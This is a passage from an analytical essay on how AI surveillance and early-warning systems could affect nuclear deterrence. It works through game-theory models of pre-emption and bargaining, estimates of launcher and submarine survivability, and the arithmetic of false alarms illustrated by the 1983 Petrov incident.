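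It is less clear how far this applies to nuclear war, because the trap requires hawks, and in this model hawks exist only if θ is greater than φ. Since θ cannot exceed 0.5, there are hawks only if war costs each side less than half of the disputed territory. If war costs ten times the territory, no type attacks a rival that it expects to wait, and peace is always an equilibrium. If costs were then spread widely enough to satisfy the uniqueness condition, almost every type would be a dove, and peace would be the only equilibrium. Waltz's argument therefore holds even when a state is unsure how reluctant its rival is to fight, as long as an attacker cannot escape the cost of war. A government that privately believed it could disarm its rival would expect to escape most of that cost and would behave like a hawk. Its rivals would have to estimate how likely they were to face such a government.

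### Slightly different readings of the same fact

So far, each side's private information has been only about itself. Rivals may also be uncertain about something that affects them both, such as the size of the first-strike advantage with current technology. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies this kind of uncertainty. In a global game, the actual payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small error.

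The earlier attack game, with a public cost of 0.1 and φ at 0.3, has two equilibria when θ is between 0.1 and 0.4. Suppose θ could be almost anything, and each government's estimate of it is off by at most 0.01, with errors in either direction equally likely. A government that reads a value above 0.4 will attack whatever it expects its rival to do. One that reads exactly 0.4 thinks there is an even chance that its rival has read a higher value and will attack. Attacking therefore raises its expected payoff by 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.15, so it attacks too. The same reasoning applies to successively lower readings until 0.25, where the gain reaches zero. Similar reasoning starts from readings below 0.1, where waiting is always better, and shows that a government will wait at any reading below 0.25.

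The range with two equilibria is now split in half. Governments that estimate a value below 0.25 wait, and those that estimate a higher one attack. Making the errors in these estimates a hundred times smaller does not move the dividing line. Even with excellent estimates, a government close to the line cannot tell which side its rival's estimate is on.

Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two actions, vanishing noise selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action a player would choose if it thought the other player was equally likely to take either action, which slides on MIT OpenCourseWare describe as roughly the best response to a uniform belief. Both players may prefer the other equilibrium. For example, when θ is 0.3, both states attack even though both would be much better off at peace.

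Real nuclear politics has more than two players and more than two options. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the result to any number of players and actions and finds that there is still a single outcome as the noise vanishes. But which outcome it is may depend on fine details of the noise. If that applies to nuclear rivals, predicting the outcome might require knowing how their intelligence estimates go wrong as well as how often.

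### When more weapons help peace and when they harm it

In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) used a global game to ask whether arming both sides equally makes peace more secure. In each period, two groups choose whether to stay peaceful or attack. If both stay peaceful, they receive a benefit and the game continues to another period, but an attack by either ends the game. A group gets *F* if it strikes first, *W* if both strike together and *S* if it is attacked by surprise, where *F* > *W* > *S*. The value of lasting peace is *V*.

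Under complete information, peace can last if *F* is no greater than *V*. The only danger is the predatory motive, the temptation to attack a peaceful neighbour. More weapons on both sides always help peace last because they make every kind of war worse, including *F*.

If the groups observe the benefits of peace with a tiny error, each becomes unsure what the other will do. This doubt is called strategic risk. Peace now requires *F* + *W* − *S* to be less than *V*. The added term, *W* − *S*, is the pre-emptive motive, or how much better it is to attack an aggressive rival than to be caught waiting. More weapons lower *F*, but they may lower *S* much faster than *W*, which can make peace harder to keep. The table uses invented payoffs and sets *V* at 10.

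| Weapons on both sides | *F* | *W* | *S* | *F* + *W* − *S* | Peace under complete information | Peace under strategic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 7 | 4 | 2 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate | 6.5 | 3 | −2 | 11.5 | Yes | No |
| Very destructive | −48 | −50 | −51 | −47 | Yes | Yes |
| Very destructive, but a first strike mostly disarms the victim | 8 | −20 | −60 | 48 | Yes | No |

Chassang and Padro i Miquel derive the pattern that the first three rows follow. They suggest that it could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the Cold War from turning into direct combat while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. They did not test this explanation against data, and the model can fit many patterns because its result depends on how steeply damage rises with the stock of weapons.

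Their reassuring result about nuclear weapons depends on assuming that when arsenals are huge, it hardly matters who fires first. In the last row, that assumption no longer holds. Attacking a peaceful rival is still worse for the attacker than lasting peace, so an analyst who assumed complete information would see no danger. Under strategic risk, the victim's enormous loss is enough to make both sides strike.

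In the same model, strengthening one side under complete information only makes it more tempted to attack. Under strategic risk, a very large gap in strength can unexpectedly help keep the peace, because neither side has much reason to pre-empt. The strong side has little to fear from a first strike, and the weak side gains little by launching one. The weak side must still be able to do enough damage to deter an unprovoked attack. The experiment by Abbink, Dong and Huang does not contradict this, even though strikes rose when one player started slightly ahead. A lead of half a rocket in that game was enough to ruin the other player without any reply, and the weaker side in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model must be able to prevent such a disarming strike.

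### When every type attacks

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reach a bleaker result. In their model, two countries are uncertain whether offence or defence has the advantage, and each gets a private signal about it. They face a prisoner's dilemma if offence has the advantage and a stag hunt if defence does. Under two further conditions, the only equilibrium is for both countries to defect, however strongly their signals favour defence.

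One condition is that a country with a low enough signal is certain that it is in the prisoner's dilemma. The other is that each country with a higher signal thinks its rival's signal is lower than its own with a probability greater than *b*/(*w* + *b*). Here *b* is what a country would lose in the stag hunt by attacking instead of cooperating if its rival is peaceful, and *w* is what it would gain by doing so if its rival is aggressive. If the errors are symmetric, the probability that the rival's signal is lower is one half, so the second condition holds whenever *w* is greater than *b*.

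Suppose one country observes the balance exactly and the other's signal is off by at most 0.01. A country whose signal favours defence by more than 0.01 is certain that the game is a stag hunt. Above 0.02, it is certain that its rival is certain of this too. Above 0.03, it is certain that its rival is certain that it is certain. Cooperation requires enough confidence at every level, and no signal is high enough to provide that.

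Peace survived in the earlier global game when θ was low enough, because waiting was then the best choice whatever the rival did, and so some governments were certain to wait. But in Acharya and Ramsay's stag hunt, the payoffs stay the same however strongly the signal favours defence. So no country is ever certain to cooperate, and nothing stops the cascade, as in the Hobbesian trap without doves.

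They do not claim that the conditions usually hold. In one example, a country loses 8 by attacking a peaceful rival and gains only 4 by pre-empting an aggressive one. There is then an equilibrium in which each country cooperates whenever its signal exceeds about 2.15 times the largest possible error. They think the model suits the outbreak of the First World War better than that of the Second, and they describe the endless chain of beliefs as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions, which seems the right way to read it. The comparison between *b* and *w* is the part that carries over to real crises. A secure second-strike force makes *b* very large and *w* small.

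### Intentions and capabilities

A rival's cost of attacking affects what it intends to do but not how a war would turn out, while its hidden strength affects both. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, illustrate the difference with two cases. In the 1930s Britain knew a fair amount about Germany's armaments but was unsure how far Hitler would go. In 1973 Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight, but did not know how well it would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

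They ask whether negotiation can prevent war in each case if either side may reject any settlement and fight. Their method covers every possible bargaining procedure by using a theorem called the revelation principle. It shows that a simpler procedure, in which each side reports its type and has no reason to lie, can achieve whatever any other procedure achieves in equilibrium. If no such simpler procedure guarantees peace, then no procedure does.

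When only the costs of war are private, at least one procedure always avoids war. If everyone knows that A would win 60% of the time, an arbitrator can offer A 60% of the territory and B 40%. War would give each side the same share on average, minus its costs, so both accept the offer however large or small those costs are. States may not choose to bargain this way, because a government that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer may prefer to risk war for a better deal.

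Hidden strength makes war harder to avoid. Suppose B would win a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is strong, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong B expects 0.6 from fighting, so it will not settle for less. If B could get 0.6 without a fight just by claiming to be strong, a weak B would claim it too. A guaranteed peace would therefore leave A with 0.4 whether B is strong or weak. But A expects 0.5 from fighting, since B is probably weak, so it refuses. Baliga and Sjöström derive the lowest possible chance of war, which is 10% with these numbers. To reach it, a strong B must fight 40% of the time, because that risk stops a weak B from bluffing.

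If both sides' strength is hidden and they do not bargain, the result is much worse. Suppose each side's strength is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and A's chance of winning is 0.5 plus half the difference between its strength and B's. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and there is no first-strike advantage. In Baliga and Sjöström's version of this game, every state with a strength above 0.4 attacks, and the chance of war is 84%. Fear plays no part in this, because a state's choice matters only if its rival waits, and a rival that waits is probably weak, which makes attacking it look attractive. Even the best bargaining procedure could not bring the chance of war below 30%.

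Fey and Ramsay's impossibility result holds only when the two sides' combined costs of war are below a threshold, which depends on how uncertain the balance of power is. In the last example the threshold is 0.5. Above the threshold, some procedure can guarantee peace, and one always exists if the combined costs exceed the value of everything in dispute. Fey and Ramsay consider costs that high unlikely in most real conflicts, but a full nuclear exchange would almost certainly reach them. The impossibility result therefore applies most directly to limited conventional wars between nuclear-armed states.

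Fey and Ramsay's result may also apply to disarming strikes. Their proof adds up what the most confident type of each side expects from war and shows that no settlement can satisfy both if the sum exceeds the whole prize. Their model has no first-strike advantage, but the sum can be calculated with one. If each of two governments might secretly have a way to disarm the other and expect 0.9 of the prize from using it, a guaranteed peace would have to offer them a total of 1.8 times the prize. The terrible consequences of a failed strike would not make peace easier to guarantee, because neither of these types expects to fail.

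Scholars disagree about whether such mutual optimism can cause war between rational states. Fey and Ramsay earlier proved that it cannot in a class of models where war requires both sides to choose it. Slantchev and Tarar (2010) disputed that conclusion in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. It seems fairly clear that Fey and Ramsay's proof does not cover a surprise nuclear attack, since the attacker can start the war alone.

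### What hidden AI quality conceals

Much of what a government would want to hide about its military AI is a capability. Software that can pick out a submarine from ocean noise improves its owner's prospects in war and worsens the rival's, whatever either government intends. The rival cannot infer the software's accuracy by counting launchers, and a country with a poor system has the same reason to exaggerate as the weak state in the bargaining example. Hidden AI quality is therefore closer to Egypt's problem in 1973 than to Britain's in the 1930s, and harder to settle by negotiation.

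Some of the uncertainty about an adversary concerns intentions. A leader's readiness to attack depends partly on how much they trust a machine's warning and how far they would let it shorten the time for debate. These attitudes work like the private costs in the Hobbesian trap, and a rival's beliefs about them could start or stop a cascade even if the software never changed.

Rivals also share some uncertainty about what the technology can do. If machine learning makes submarines easy to detect, it probably does so for more than one navy, and each government will run its own trials and reach a slightly different estimate of how well it works. This situation resembles a global game, in which good estimates on both sides do not prevent war if the first-strike advantage is large enough.

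All of these models assume that a state knows its own type, which is doubtful with AI. A system that has tracked submarines only in exercises may fail against a crew that is trying to deceive it, and the government that owns it may not find out until it relies on the system in a war. That government could then act like the strong state in the bargaining example when it is actually the weak one. It would not be bluffing, so a procedure that makes bluffing unprofitable would not correct the mistake.

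## AI surveillance and the survival of retaliatory forces

AI surveillance increases the advantage of striking first only if it helps an attacker stop weapons that would otherwise be used to retaliate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the policy analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani list three ways to defeat a second-strike capability. An attacker can destroy the whole arsenal at once, cut the links that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Most of the dispute over AI concerns the first method, because mobile launchers and submarines survive by hiding, and machine learning is good at finding objects in large amounts of data.

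### From detection to destruction

To destroy a truck-mounted missile launcher, an attacker must detect it, recognise it, pass its position to a weapon and hit it before it drives away. AI helps most with detection and recognition. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, and pictures of Chinese launchers are easy to find because China parades them through Beijing. A program trained on such pictures could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search.

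Cheaper satellites supply the data for this surveillance. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare the French SPOT satellites of 1986 to 1993 with the SkySats of the company Planet. The SPOT satellites cost $200 million and could make out details about 10 metres across, while SkySats cost less than $5 million and can make out details half a metre across. Planet's 21 SkySats photograph a given place about six times a day, and the company plans to raise this to as many as 30.

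Thirty pictures a day is one every 48 minutes. A launcher driving at 40 km/h (an invented speed) could be 32 km away by the next picture, so the attacker needs almost continuous tracking. It must also allow for the weapon's flight. In 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of a land-based missile between the United States and Russia or China, the same launcher could travel 20 km in any direction. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, covering that circle takes about 44 warheads. A submarine firing on a low trajectory could hit a target 2,000 km away in 10 minutes, according to Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, and that would cut the number to about five. (Launchers that have to stay on roads would need fewer, and gaps between the circles would add some.)

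Horowitz also argues that an attacker needs more than a launcher's location at one moment. It has to track every launcher in a large country simultaneously, send the positions to its weapons and strike, all while the launchers keep moving. Small failures at each step compound. If detection, recognition, communication and the strike itself each work 97% of the time, the attacker destroys a given launcher only 89% of the time. To reach 99%, each step must work about 99.75% of the time.

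### Launchers on land

MacDonald (2021), in *Hide and Seek*, simulated tracking mobile launchers with radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. He found that it would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. That price may already be out of date. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of reaching low orbit at about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.

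Countermeasures were a bigger obstacle than price. MacDonald also found that cheap or already available ones would defeat the satellites. Lalwani's examples include netting over roads, decoy vehicles and, in a war, attacks on the satellites. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald argues that other scholars underestimate how well launchers can survive because they assume countries will operate them badly. He thinks simple changes in how crews operate the launchers are enough to protect them today.

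*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), published by the American think tank FPRI, had concluded that the United States and others were increasingly able to attack mobile nuclear forces. The two findings are compatible, since this ability can grow for years and still be insufficient for a disarming strike.

China and Russia can disperse their launchers when they go on high alert. A surprise attack in peacetime might therefore catch many launchers at known bases, even without AI. Tracking matters most once a crisis has begun and the launchers have dispersed, which is also when each side has most reason to fear a first strike.

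### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. The ocean is noisy, and nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, from instruments that measure how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and from satellite radar used to search for wakes on the surface.

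In the newest technical assessment, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) also expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Better software cannot fully make up for a quieter target, because a detector sensitive enough to catch fainter signals also raises more false alarms. New sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than in distant seas. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in defended waters close to their coasts, where such sensors could warn of approaching American submarines. American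 missile submarines instead hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. New sensors could therefore protect Chinese submarines while doing little to endanger American ones.

Others expect more from the technology. An article from City St George's, University of London, predicts that networked drones and new sensors will make even the quietest submarine harder to hide. Pimpale suggests using satellite radar to find submarines' wakes, and lasers to find the submarines themselves within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. But Sanchez found no real gain from sensors in space. Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal a submarine only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow it. Horowitz doubts they could, because such drones are small and short of power, and communicating underwater is difficult.

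One side has held a temporary tracking advantage before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says this tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

Forecasts over decades also depend on how fast research moves. A paper from OpenAI describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The next ten years would then bring a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed. The scenario is not a prediction, and faster research would also produce quieter submarines and better decoys. The danger would be greatest if only one side had the faster research.

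### How many launchers survive

The table repeats the earlier 20-warhead calculation for 100 mobile launchers, again assuming the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 90% success rate against 100 launchers would leave about ten able to retaliate. Even at 99%, the attacker would have only a 37% chance of destroying all 100, as the table shows, and that chance would fall to 5% if the defender had 300.

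A country has few nuclear-armed submarines, so each has to be very hard to find. An attacker with a 99% chance of sinking each of ten submarines would have about a 90% chance of sinking them all. Winter-Levy estimates that a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

### When launchers live or die together

AI casts doubt on the assumption that launchers are detected independently of one another, because the same recognition program may examine every image. A program that has learned to spot launchers under netting may expose all of them, but a new kind of camouflage may cause it to miss most of them.

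Suppose there is an 80% chance that the program works, in which case the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 99.9%. There is a 20% chance that the defender has fooled it, in which case that probability drops to 50%. The average success rate is still 90%, so ten launchers still survive on average. But the chance that none survives is now 72%, instead of 3 in 100,000. When the program fails, about 50 launchers survive.

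When attacks on different launchers tend to succeed or fail together, a completely successful strike is more likely for any given average success rate, but extra weapons help less. If failures are independent, firing two missiles at each launcher raises the chance of destroying it from 90% to 99%. But if a targeting program has mistaken decoys for launchers, the second missile goes to the same decoy as the first. If the program fails 20% of the time, no number of missiles will raise the attacker's chance of complete success much above 80%.

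The defender also gains only limited protection from building more launchers of the same kind. Adding 200 would reduce the attacker's chance of complete success only from 72% to 59%. Having different kinds of weapons helps more. If the attacker needed separate methods against launchers, submarines and silos, and each had an independent 72% chance of complete success, all three would succeed only 38% of the time. Britain does not have this protection because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

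### What an attacker cannot rehearse

An attacker can test its missiles on a range and practise following a single submarine. It can learn a good deal about independent failures from these trials, but much less about the 80% figure, which depends on how a whole country's forces would behave under attack. Winter-Levy points out that no state can rehearse a strike against every enemy submarine. A state also cannot safely test malware on a rival's nuclear command network, since the intrusion might look like the start of an attack. It has to use a model of the network instead, which can only be as accurate as its knowledge of that secret system.

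If an attacker could run full rehearsals, it would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the chance of a shared failure was below 10%, and about 300 to be as confident that it was below 1%. Peacetime tracking can provide some evidence, because the attacker can check whether the program's predicted positions were right. But a careful rival may hide its best decoys until a war.

Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an adviser who said that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. A cautious president would want to know how anyone had verified the claim.

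### The prize that would justify a strike

The threshold formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* turns these probabilities into a decision. As before, π is the probability that the strike disarms the rival, *D* is the damage if it fails, and *I* is a cost paid either way. The smallest prize that would justify a strike is:

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

The table below uses invented values of 1,000 for *D* and 10 for *I*. Its first four probabilities come from the examples with 100 launchers.

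| Attacker's success against each launcher | π | Smallest prize, *V*\* |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, independent | 0.00003 | More than 30 million |
| 99%, independent | 0.366 | 1,760 |
| 90% on average, shared | 0.724 | 395 |
| 99.9%, independent | 0.905 | 116 |
| Almost certain | 0.99 | 20 |

In the first row, no imaginable prize would justify a strike. In the second, the prize must be worth about 1.75 times everything retaliation would destroy. In the third, two-fifths of that is enough, although the average success rate is the same as in the first.

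The formula gives waiting a value of zero because it assumes the rival will stay peaceful unless attacked. If a government instead sees a 20% chance that its rival will strike first and cause damage of 1,000, waiting is worth −200. When π is 0.724, the smallest prize that would justify a strike then drops from 395 to 119. When π is 0.905, the government would strike even with nothing to win. Better tracking is therefore more dangerous between rivals that fear being attacked than the basic formula implies.

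The formula also treats every retaliation as equally damaging, whether one launcher survives or 50. That is reasonable if losing one city is already intolerable. But a state with good missile defences might stop a few missiles but not 50, so the case for a disarming strike often includes a plan to build such defences.

### Could a lead in AI disarm a rival?

Claims that technology is eroding deterrence are older than today's AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* cites two scholars who warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, was ending. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found that missiles had become much more accurate since the Cold War. Pimpale builds on their work to argue that low-yield warheads could now destroy silos with little fallout, and could kill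 tens of thousands of people instead of millions. In the formula, this would lower *I* by making a strike less damaging morally and politically. According to The Trumpet's *AI and the End of 'Mutually Assured Destruction'*, a 2018 RAND Corporation paper suggested that AI could upend mutual assured destruction by 2040.

Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been too expensive but never physically impossible. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, because much of the cost of aerospace products comes from intellectual work. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while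 its rival still paid the old prices. The rival might spend more to add each launcher than the leader would spend to defeat it.

His figures do not quite support this conclusion for missile defence. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold to $100,000. But the tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make the two prices equal, and the rival could still add decoys, which are cheaper than either.

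The United States is pursuing orbital interceptors as part of its Golden Dome missile defence. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) estimates that a constellation would need from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and that its owner would have to keep replacing them as they fell out of orbit. Russia and China could easily adopt highly effective countermeasures. Winter-Levy notes that even a perfect missile shield would not stop a weapon smuggled in or sent by underwater drone.

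A lagging country also does not have to match its rival's AI to keep a deterrent. An article in Lawfare points out that the first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment and that missiles can work with 1950s technology. Hiding a truck under a net does not require machine learning either. But the lagging country would need time to respond, and Lalwani accepts that a very sudden leap in AI could change the calculation. Pimpale's case is therefore most plausible for a large and abrupt lead.

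He thinks a treaty is unlikely because the leading country would have no reason to join one that helped only its rival. But the leading country may have a reason, because the stronger state in the attack game with unequal first-strike advantages would have gained if its rival's weapons had been safer from attack.

### AI as a tool for hiding

Edward Geist, who wrote the RAND paper with Andrew Lohn, later made one of the main arguments on the other side. Lonergan (2025) summarises it in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, writing that AI may improve deception instead of giving commanders a perfect view of the battlefield. It would then act as a "fog of war machine" and help deterrence hold.

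Decoys could help a retaliatory force survive AI surveillance. Suppose a country mixes its 100 launchers with 400 imitations, and the attacker's program recognises each real launcher with an independent probability of 95%. The chance that it recognises all 100 is 0.6%. The attacker can set the program to flag anything doubtful, but the attacker must then strike many of the imitations too. At five warheads per vehicle, hitting all 500 would take 2,500 warheads.

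A defender can also corrupt what the program learns. Winter-Levy suggests that countries could alter their missile tests to mislead the algorithms a rival is training for missile defence. They could similarly alter their launchers' movements when satellites pass overhead. Such tricks are especially useful because they can make the program fail against the whole force at once.

Decoys may leave both the attacker and the defender unsure whether a strike would succeed, and that uncertainty can frighten the defender. The defender cannot test its decoys against a rival's secret program, and if that program learns to recognise one decoy, it may recognise every other decoy of the same design.

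### When belief is enough

A government decides whether to strike based on how well it believes it can track its rival's launchers. Suppose its tracking lets it destroy 90% of them, but it believes it can destroy 99.9%. It thinks it has a 90% chance of disarming its rival when the real chance is 3 in 100,000. With the invented costs used earlier, it would strike for a prize of 116 and probably face retaliation from about ten launchers.

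The defender can also make the opposite mistake and wrongly believe that its rival can find its launchers. It then has the same reason to fire them early as a state whose launchers are exposed. Shanahan warns that AI tracking could erode confidence in retaliation and so increase the incentive to strike pre-emptively. If the rival learns of the defender's belief, it may become afraid too, even if it knows that its own tracking does not work.

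Pimpale expects governments to react before anyone has built the systems he describes. They might enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, or threaten their rivals' satellites, AI companies and chip industries. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) extend this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. If governments believe AGI would give its owner decisive power over everyone else, they have a reason to go to war to stop a rival from getting it, and a stronger one if the rival cannot credibly promise not to dominate them. Such a war would be preventive, since the attacker would be acting on a forecast and need not believe that its rival was about to strike.

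Horowitz expects that people will tend to overestimate a military technology early on and may underestimate it later, after it has disappointed them. Governments could therefore at first fear tracking systems that do not work. Later, a country might dismiss reports of a real improvement and leave its launchers exposed to a rival that knew the reports were true.

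## AI in early warning and the risk of false alarms

Under a launch-on-warning policy, leaders have to decide whether to fire based on what sensors and computers report in the first minutes after a suspected attack. AI could make those reports faster and more accurate, but it could also make people less willing to question a false one.

### From sensor to leader

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how a warning moved through the Soviet system. Satellites watched American missile fields for the heat of rocket engines. A computer processed the data and raised an alarm for a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The duty officer at the satellite command centre checked the equipment and the visual picture, then sent an assessment to the early-warning army. From there it went to the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff,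 which could set up a conference call with the country's leaders. AI could help or do harm at each of these steps.

| Step | What AI could improve | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | It picks out a faint launch sooner | An enemy sends signals designed to fool it |
| Classifier | It separates missiles from reflected sunlight | It confidently mislabels something absent from its training data |
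| Officer | It gathers other evidence while the officer checks | The officer accepts its verdict without checking |
| Leader | It leaves more minutes for the decision | The leader does not know how uncertain the warning is |

Shanahan warns that errors can also pass from one connected system to the next. If a program mislabels a cloud and a language model then summarises the result, the leader may read a fluent report that omits how uncertain the original label was.

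### The 1983 alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was commanding the bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Oko satellites when the system's computer reported one American missile launch and then four more. He correctly judged it a false alarm. The Soviet military had accepted the satellite system for service only nine months earlier. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write that Petrov recalled the system giving the alarm its "highest" confidence, while a siren sounded and a red screen flashed "launch". He put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

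Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the satellite, the sun and a missile base in Montana were almost exactly in line. High clouds above the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out background sunlight, but that night the angle let far more of it in.

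Petrov doubted the alarm because he thought a surprise attack unlikely and did not believe the United States would start a war with only five missiles. The system was also new, false alarms were common, and the visual check showed no launch. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Podvig disputes the popular account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the warning from his superiors. The alarm apparently went to the General Staff automatically, followed by Petrov's assessment that it was false. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) counts at least three levels of assessment above Petrov's command centre. Even if everyone at those levels had believed the alarm, they would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch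 order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig relies largely on memoirs and interviews because almost no documents on Soviet accidents are available, but his account fits what is known of Soviet planning. Petrov made a good decision under pressure, but he was probably not the only safeguard.

### Training on an attack that has never happened

Developers of a warning classifier have plenty of data from days without an attack. Forden and colleagues point out that by 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of data on natural events that could confuse its satellites. Developers can also record individual missile tests, but they have only simulations of a large nuclear attack.

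A simulation includes only what its designers think of. The Oko engineers knew that sunlight was a problem and designed the orbit to avoid it, but they did not foresee the alignment of September 1983. If they had trained a classifier on simulated data, they would probably have left that alignment out of the simulation. They would also have had to guess how the United States would attack, as Petrov did when he believed that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. A classifier that learned the same rule could label a small but real strike a false alarm.

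Developers can test an AI warning program for false alarms much more easily than for missed attacks. Suppose an early-warning centre works in eight-hour watches. About 3,000 watches without a false alarm, or a little under three years, would give 95% confidence that false alarms occur in fewer than 0.1% of watches. No number of quiet watches would show whether the program could detect an attack.

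### What an alarm means

Take an invented detector that raises an alarm in 99% of watches in which an attack occurs and in 0.1% of those in which none does. With three watches a day, it would give about one false alarm a year. If *q* is the chance of an attack during a watch before any alarm sounds, the chance that an alarm is real is:

0.99*q* / (0.99*q* + 0.001(1 − *q*))

The table applies this to ten million watches in peacetime and ten million in a crisis.

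| | Peacetime | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack before an alarm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Attacks | 100 | 100,000 |
| Attacks that set off an alarm | 99 | 99,000 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 1% | 91% |

The peacetime figure is based on about a 1% chance of attack each year. The crisis figure is extreme, because at that rate an attack within a month would be more likely than not.

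People can easily mistake the detector's 99% detection rate for the chance that an alarm is real, which in peacetime would make an alarm seem about 100 times more credible than it is. A similar confusion may have contributed to an American false alarm on 5 October 1960. According to *Man and Machine* (2013), a warning radar gave an alarm at a level that supposedly meant a 99.9% likelihood of attack. No sensor can justify such a figure alone, because the likelihood also depends on how probable an attack was beforehand. With the invented detector, Petrov's 50/50 estimate would imply that, before the alarm, he had put the chance of an attack during his watch at about 1 in 1,000.

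AI could help most by reducing false alarms. If it cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to 9% in peacetime and 99% in a crisis. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change either number.

A second, independent sensor helps even more. If a radar with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of a real attack in peacetime rises from 1% to 91%. If the radar raises no alarm in a crisis, the chance falls from 91% to 9%. But radar detects missiles later than satellites do. Forden and colleagues estimate that Soviet radars gave leaders up to 15 minutes to decide, and that the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. Waiting for the radar would use half that time. And if one AI program interprets the data from both sensors, a single flaw could make both give the same false alarm.

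### The same alarm, different decisions

Whether a leader should launch also depends on how well the country's weapons can survive an attack. With the payoffs used earlier for half-exposed forces, launching gives −100 if the attack is real, compared with −120 for waiting. If the alarm is false, launching gives −42.5, compared with 0 for waiting. Launching is the better choice only if the alarm is more than 68% likely to be real. A state with well-hidden forces does better by waiting, even if the attack is real.

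| | Peacetime alarm, 1% likely to be real | Crisis alarm, 91% likely to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Well-hidden forces | Wait | Wait |
| Half-exposed forces | Wait | Launch |

The software is identical in all four cases. In the one case where the state launches, there is still a 9% chance that its rival has done nothing.

Soviet planners chose to wait until an attack had hit before retaliating. One document that Podvig cites suggests they expected only about 15% of their mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s they began preparing to retaliate while an attack was still under way, though only after the first nuclear explosions. The American system, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, is prepared to launch on warning.

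Russia's present policy is less clear. In its 2020 doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. A 2024 revision also covers a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the basic procedures have probably stayed the same, and that the government may have published these statements to keep potential attackers uncertain.

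### When each side fears the other's false alarms

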